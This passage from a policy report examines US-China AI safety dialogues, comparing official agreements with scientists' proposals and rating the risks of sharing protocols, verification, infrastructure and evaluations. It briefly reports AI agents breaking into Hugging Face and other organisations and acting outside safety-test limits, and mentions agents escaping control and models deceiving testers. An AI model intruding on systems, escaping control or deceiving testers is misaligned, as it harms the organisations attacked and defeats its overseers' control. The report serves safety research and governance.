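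- a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to do so
- a wider discussion of AI governance that includes other countries

华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted the article, which describes the policy window as open. The first two subjects closely match Sun's suggestions. Sun's centre has discussed AI risks with Americans since 2019, so its experts had time to develop these proposals before either government needed them.

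The influence could also have run from officials to experts. Experts at a well-connected Chinese centre may learn what officials are planning and then explain it to journalists. Without drafts or minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether Sun was shaping the Chinese position or describing it.

The table sets each official step beside the closest earlier proposal from the unofficial talks.

| Official step | Closest proposal from the unofficial talks | Other likely source |
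|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | None in the IDAIS statements; within the scope of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Existing American nuclear policy |
| Plan to keep advanced models from non-state actors, May 2026 | IDAIS-London, April 2026 | New models with strong cyber abilities |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | International incident reporting, IDAIS-Venice, 2024 | Cold War hotlines and the incidents of summer 2026 |
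| Exchange of testing practices, expected in November 2026 | Testing and red teaming, in several IDAIS statements and both Singapore editions | Tests that companies and safety institutes already use |
| Human role in military decisions, November 2026 | None in the IDAIS statements | The nuclear understanding of 2024 |

Every step has a plausible source outside the dialogues, and two have no counterpart in the IDAIS texts. The governments have not agreed to the scientists' most demanding requests, which were to register each other's models, open developers to international audits and make access to their markets depend on common safety standards.

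### New models, incidents and trade

Events outside the scientists' dialogues explain well why the governments started talking in 2026. The IDAIS scientists had made much the same case since 2023, but official talks lapsed for more than two years after Geneva and resumed after Anthropic's Mythos model changed expectations of what AI could do. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Mythos with putting AI safety back on the agenda. The IDAIS scientists were reacting to the same advances when they wrote in London about systems that could find flaws in every major operating system. Those advances may therefore explain why Bessent's words a month later resembled their statement.

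According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing feared that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. A protocol on misuse and crisis communication would reduce that danger, so Beijing would have wanted talks even if Chinese and American scientists had never met.

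That summer, AI models from both countries were involved in accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three organisations that month. Google's Gemini and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also acted outside the limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund. Neither government could then treat runaway agents as only the other's problem, and by late September they had agreed on a channel for reporting such incidents.

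Trade talks gave the United States and China an occasion to discuss AI, and the same officials negotiated on tariffs and AI in the same rounds of meetings. There is less evidence that the two sides exchanged safety promises for commercial favours. In what the Carnegie Endowment called a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would have eased its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Instead, it tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents still reached their understanding on military AI.

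These explanations account for the timing of the talks better than for their contents. The Mythos model gave officials a reason to meet, but it does not explain why they would begin by classifying risks or naming contacts. The two delegations could not agree on what to discuss in Geneva in 2024, but in 2026 both accepted a short list of items that experts from the two countries had discussed privately for years. The dialogues probably helped to prepare that list, though the evidence is circumstantial, and officials could have drawn much of it from older agreements on crisis hotlines.

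Even a useful list may not change much. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that what matters is whether the two governments will use the channel well, and that the channel leaves out the private sector. The companies that run the most advanced models are likely to learn of an accident before their governments do. A hotline between officials would help only if those companies report quickly, and neither government has said whether it will require them to.

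## What could rival scientists share safely, and in what kind of meeting?

Rival scientists can share reporting formats, safety procedures and tools for checking each other's claims at little risk. Sharing tests of dangerous abilities or sharing computers is riskier, though some parts of these are safe to share. A three-day meeting is long enough for scientists to agree on a text, but too short for them to teach each other to run a difficult experiment. Several national AI safety institutes pass on this kind of skill by testing models together, but China does not take part.

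### Four dangers in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues set out four ways in which joint work on AI safety could hurt a participating country. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help the rival more than the country itself. It could expose other secrets. For example, researchers may need to know the weak points of a country's networks to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack might do. And it could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by misusing shared computers.

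They then judged how serious each danger is in four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification and protocols have the meanings used throughout this report. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that researchers need for safety work, from computing clusters to testing programs such as Inspect. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

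| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

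These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and none is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues rated only the dangers and did not compare the benefits, so a topic could look good in the table simply because cooperation on it would achieve little. They add that countries need not avoid working together on infrastructure and evaluations just because cooperation there is harder.

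### Why protocols and verification are easier

Because a protocol mostly records shared knowledge, its writers don't need to reveal a new technique or give anyone access to a model, and they can leave out subjects that touch on national security. The remaining danger is political, because countries and companies sometimes use standard-setting to get rules that favour them. Bucknall and colleagues mention standards that Chinese companies pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that foreign companies in China then had to follow, but they regard such cases as exceptions.

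Verification is also fairly safe, because a verification tool checks a claim a developer has already made and need not uncover anything new. If a company says it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, an inspector can confirm this without learning how to train a better one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

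The risk rises when a tool has to work inside real chips or data centres. Its designers may need to know how the chips work, and an inspector who counts processors will also see how the owner protects the building. One side could also hide a flaw in the tool and later exploit it to fake compliance. The partners could reduce that risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. But each side is also more likely to trust a tool it helped to design.

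Verification is the only area in the table that combines fairly low danger with new engineering, but the engineering is at an early stage. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues judged that methods for proving that an AI system meets a specification were inadequate for language models, and that tools for verifying computer use were only beginning. Even a finished tool would only make claims about a system easier to believe, not make the system safer.

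Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, though sharing the cluster would make such misuse easier to notice. Sharing evaluations is also riskier, because a test of a dangerous ability contains expert knowledge about the danger.

### How safety work makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how capability spillover happens. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will choose. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

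If the people choose answers that refuse dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse them. But they also tend to choose answers that are clear, accurate and relevant, so the same training makes the model more useful. This makes it hard to share the safety benefits of RLHF without also helping another laboratory build a better product.

Testing can have a similar side effect. Testers use elicitation techniques to get a model's best performance, so that they can see how much harm it could do. One of these techniques was to tell the model to "think step by step". That instruction improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their reasoning models. A tester who explains a new elicitation technique to a rival may therefore also be helping the rival improve its models on many tasks outside the test.

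### A shared incident report

A shared form for reporting AI incidents might cover what kind of system was involved, what it did, how much harm it caused, whether the danger is over and whom to contact. Writing the form would not improve anyone's models or reveal any secrets, but filling it in might reveal some. If an AI agent escaped through a flaw in a company's security, for example, an honest report would reveal that flaw to the rival. To avoid this, the two sides could report the effects at once and the cause only after the company has fixed it. Either side could still abuse the system, since negotiators could define "incident" so that their own side rarely has to report one, and a government could send a false alarm.

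The form therefore fits the table's low ratings for protocols, but using it is riskier than drafting it. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so a private channel would be most useful for incidents that a company has not made public, and reports of those would also be the most sensitive.

### A shared biological test

Suppose two countries want to know whether a model would significantly help a non-expert with a biological weapon. They would need a set of questions or tasks, a way to score the answers, an elicitation technique and a threshold for concern.

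A test does not by itself make a model more capable, although developers sometimes train their models towards whatever a well-known test measures. Elicitation techniques could improve the rival's models in other ways, and anyone who wanted a model with this ability could use the test to measure progress. The most serious danger is that the questions would reveal which kinds of knowledge specialists think matter most. Running the test together on one side's model would add another risk, because the other side would gain some access to the model.

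The partners could lower most of these dangers by sharing only part of the test. They could agree on how many attempts a model gets, whom to compare it with, how to check that it has not already seen the questions and how to report uncertainty. Each country would then write its own questions and keep them secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives evaluators similar advice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about the purpose and method of a test, but to withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as their best ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

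This arrangement makes the results harder to compare. If a Chinese model passed a Chinese test, American experts could not check how hard the questions were. The "double-blind" testing that the Singapore scientists proposed would solve this, and Bucknall and colleagues report early experiments with secure environments that keep test questions private. Until such systems are ready for use between rivals, the two sides could share their testing methods, but they could not share the most important results in a form that the other side could check.

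The example also shows that the four areas are too broad to serve as a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in testing models for false or biased content, testing them in several languages, and studying why tests give unreliable results. They also think rivals could safely compare the software that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour. All of these involve methods and require no knowledge of weapons.

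### The argument for avoiding technical subjects

RAND was more cautious in its January 2025 commentary, because many safety techniques can also serve other purposes. A developer can use RLHF to train a model towards Communist Party ideology just as well as towards freedom and equality. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to carry them out. Research on the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

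RAND also warns that making a technology safer may encourage people to take more risks with it. American officials feared that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks for them. Similarly, China's armed forces might rely on AI sooner if it were easier to control, even if it were still unreliable. RAND accepts that talks on non-technical subjects could have this effect too.

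It still prefers those subjects, which include risk-management frameworks, how to define red lines and the experience of running a safety institute. The United States might even have more to learn from China about them than about technical safety, where RAND considered the Americans clearly ahead. At the time, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it.

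RAND acknowledges that the secrecy it advises may only delay China's researchers, who are highly skilled and will probably discover most of the same techniques sooner or later. But it argues that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if AI begins to advance much faster.

The reply is convincing for techniques that a laboratory has kept secret, but not for published ones, which Chinese researchers can read as soon as anyone else. RLHF had already been published. *Safe RLHF*, the paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite on its mixed effects, came from researchers at Peking University in 2023. Also, if a technique would make Chinese systems less likely to escape control, withholding it for six months leaves Americans exposed to such an accident for six months longer.

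The larger problem with RAND's advice is that scientists would learn the least about methods from the safest subjects. A protocol is safe to discuss largely because everyone in the room already knows what goes into it, so nobody learns a new technique. Two safety institutes that compared their risk-management frameworks might learn to organise their work better, but neither would learn a new way to test or control a model. Scientists who followed the advice strictly could still build trust and agree on reporting rules, but they couldn't share safety methods, even where the danger is small.

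### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Discussing a safe subject may still achieve nothing if the two sides understand it differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They collected the documents in April 2024 and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

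Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and picked out 430 passages, which they sorted by risk and by governance method. Two of them independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled any disagreements between themselves by discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence showed different understandings or priorities.

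| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; deliberate attacks on models; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
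| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on goals that hardly anyone would oppose, such as reliable systems. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was less complete than it first appeared. In American documents, the question was whether AI makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with existing tools such as the internet. A Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American and Chinese scientists could therefore agree to test for "chemical risk" but measure different things.

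The weak overlap on risk assessments and disclosure complicates RAND's recommendation that talks cover risk management and incident reporting. These subjects may be safe, but the two countries seem to approach them differently. That difference could be a good reason to discuss them, though scientists should not expect quick agreement.

The comparison has several weaknesses. It includes 13 documents from Chinese companies and only three from American ones, and the team did not calculate how consistently its members classified the passages. The American side depends heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has been revoked. The Chinese side is also out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about self-replication and loss of human control, but China's cybersecurity standards committee has since written about both. Saad Siddiqui, a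 lead author of both this study and the one by Bucknall and colleagues, works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding subjects for dialogue.

Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that the subjects countries agree on may not be the ones most worth discussing. They suggest a different setting for each kind of subject. Governments would discuss tests of dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would discuss the reliability of commercial products, and companies would work on watermarks. Participants in private dialogues would compare ideas such as model registration, while the IDAIS scientists could discuss how to use AI for safety research.

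### What each kind of meeting can carry

The table compares five formats by the most demanding thing that each could realistically pass on.

| Format | What it can carry | Main limit | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day statement meeting | Statements of concern, a research agenda, the outline of a protocol | Too little time for experiments | IDAIS |
| Standing technical group | A finished protocol, verification tools, written methods | The same experts must return for years | Internet standards groups |
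| Joint testing exercise | Test methods and some tacit knowledge | Partners need models and tests they are willing to share | Exercises by national AI safety institutes |
| Exchange of researchers | Tacit knowledge | Visitors see much of the host's other work | Chinese specialists at Los Alamos |
| Neutral laboratory | Large joint experiments and the skills to run them | Cost, and possible misuse of powerful computers | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

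Guest and colleagues wrote their 2023 guide, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for meetings of the first kind. They advise organisers to put technical questions on the agenda, such as new findings on why models misbehave. Technical questions have a right answer more often than political ones, so people from rival countries can work on them together. Their precedent is the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists discussed the hazards of genetic engineering. Paul Berg, the conference's main organiser, thought that practical discussions, such as how to create organisms that could not live outside a laboratory, kept the participants engaged.

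This advice is hard to combine with the guide's warning about technical specifics. An organiser who followed both would let scientists discuss why a model deceives its testers but stop them before they explained how to train a better model. Such a conversation could improve a research agenda, but it would rarely give anyone a method.

Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to consider how many participants to replace between sessions, since newcomers add contacts but relationships grow stronger when the same people keep meeting. A series that mainly produces statements can include many newcomers, but a standing technical group needs continuity, because its members must remember why they rejected earlier designs and learn how far they can trust each other. The warhead safety exchange between American and Russian engineers lasted more than a decade. A standing group on verification would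 be a good first step beyond statements, because Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in much of that work and the tools need years of development.

The guide's advice on neutrality matters even more for a shared laboratory than for a meeting. It recommends funders without strong political ties and suggests Singapore and Switzerland as locations, since both have fairly good relations with the two countries. The Pugwash Conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism. A laboratory would cost far more than a conference, so neutral money would be harder to find. Bucknall and colleagues describe a shared computing cluster that could also be used to test verification tools. However, their examples of large scientific partnerships include ITER, an international fusion project that was nine years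 behind schedule.

Three other obstacles affect the more ambitious formats. American researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and make sure that what they share complies with export controls. China's travel approvals for leading AI specialists would make long stays abroad harder to arrange. Fear of sabotage would be greatest in a shared laboratory, where each side would run experiments on systems that the other could have tampered with.

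### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The best current example of countries collaborating on testing is a network of national AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, which has run three joint exercises. In the second, in February 2025, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, on AI agents, appeared that July (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

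UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how participants divided the work in the third exercise. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and other members translated them and checked the results. UK AISI led a second part on cyberattacks. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same public tests on two models, and then each changed different settings.

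The participants were less interested in ranking the models than in learning how to test agents, and several of their findings are the kind of detail that researchers often leave out of papers:

- Two AI models that served as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.
- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), led to almost no additional successes.
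- Making a model's answers more random lowered one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's.
- Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the two models failed, so some failures may have been the testers' fault.

A team that knows these things can avoid wasting money on computing or concluding that a model is safe because the test was broken. Institutes learned them by running tests and reading the agents' transcripts together, which the IDAIS scientists do not do.

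The institutes also kept the risks low by using public cyberattack tests and giving the models anonymous labels, so nobody had to reveal a secret test or hand a closed model to a rival. The exercise was less sensitive than a biological test would have been, and its results are more informative about testing methods than about the most dangerous abilities.

The British and Australian accounts of the second and third exercises do not list China among the participants, although Mandarin was one of the nine languages in the third. China is also not a member of the network. UK AISI lists ten members in 2026, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and the EU. The members have published their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, which covers elicitation among other things. Chinese researchers can read the guide, but they have no part in the experiments and discussions behind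 it.

Bringing China into the network would be politically difficult. The American government's AI testing centre, which is part of the standards agency NIST, said in February 2026 that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). The other members might also worry that a dispute between Washington and Beijing would stop their work. A separate American-Chinese exercise might be easier to arrange, and could form part of the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. The two governments could begin as the network did, with public tests and models whose weights anyone can download. Each side could run the same tasks at home, and then the two could compare transcripts.
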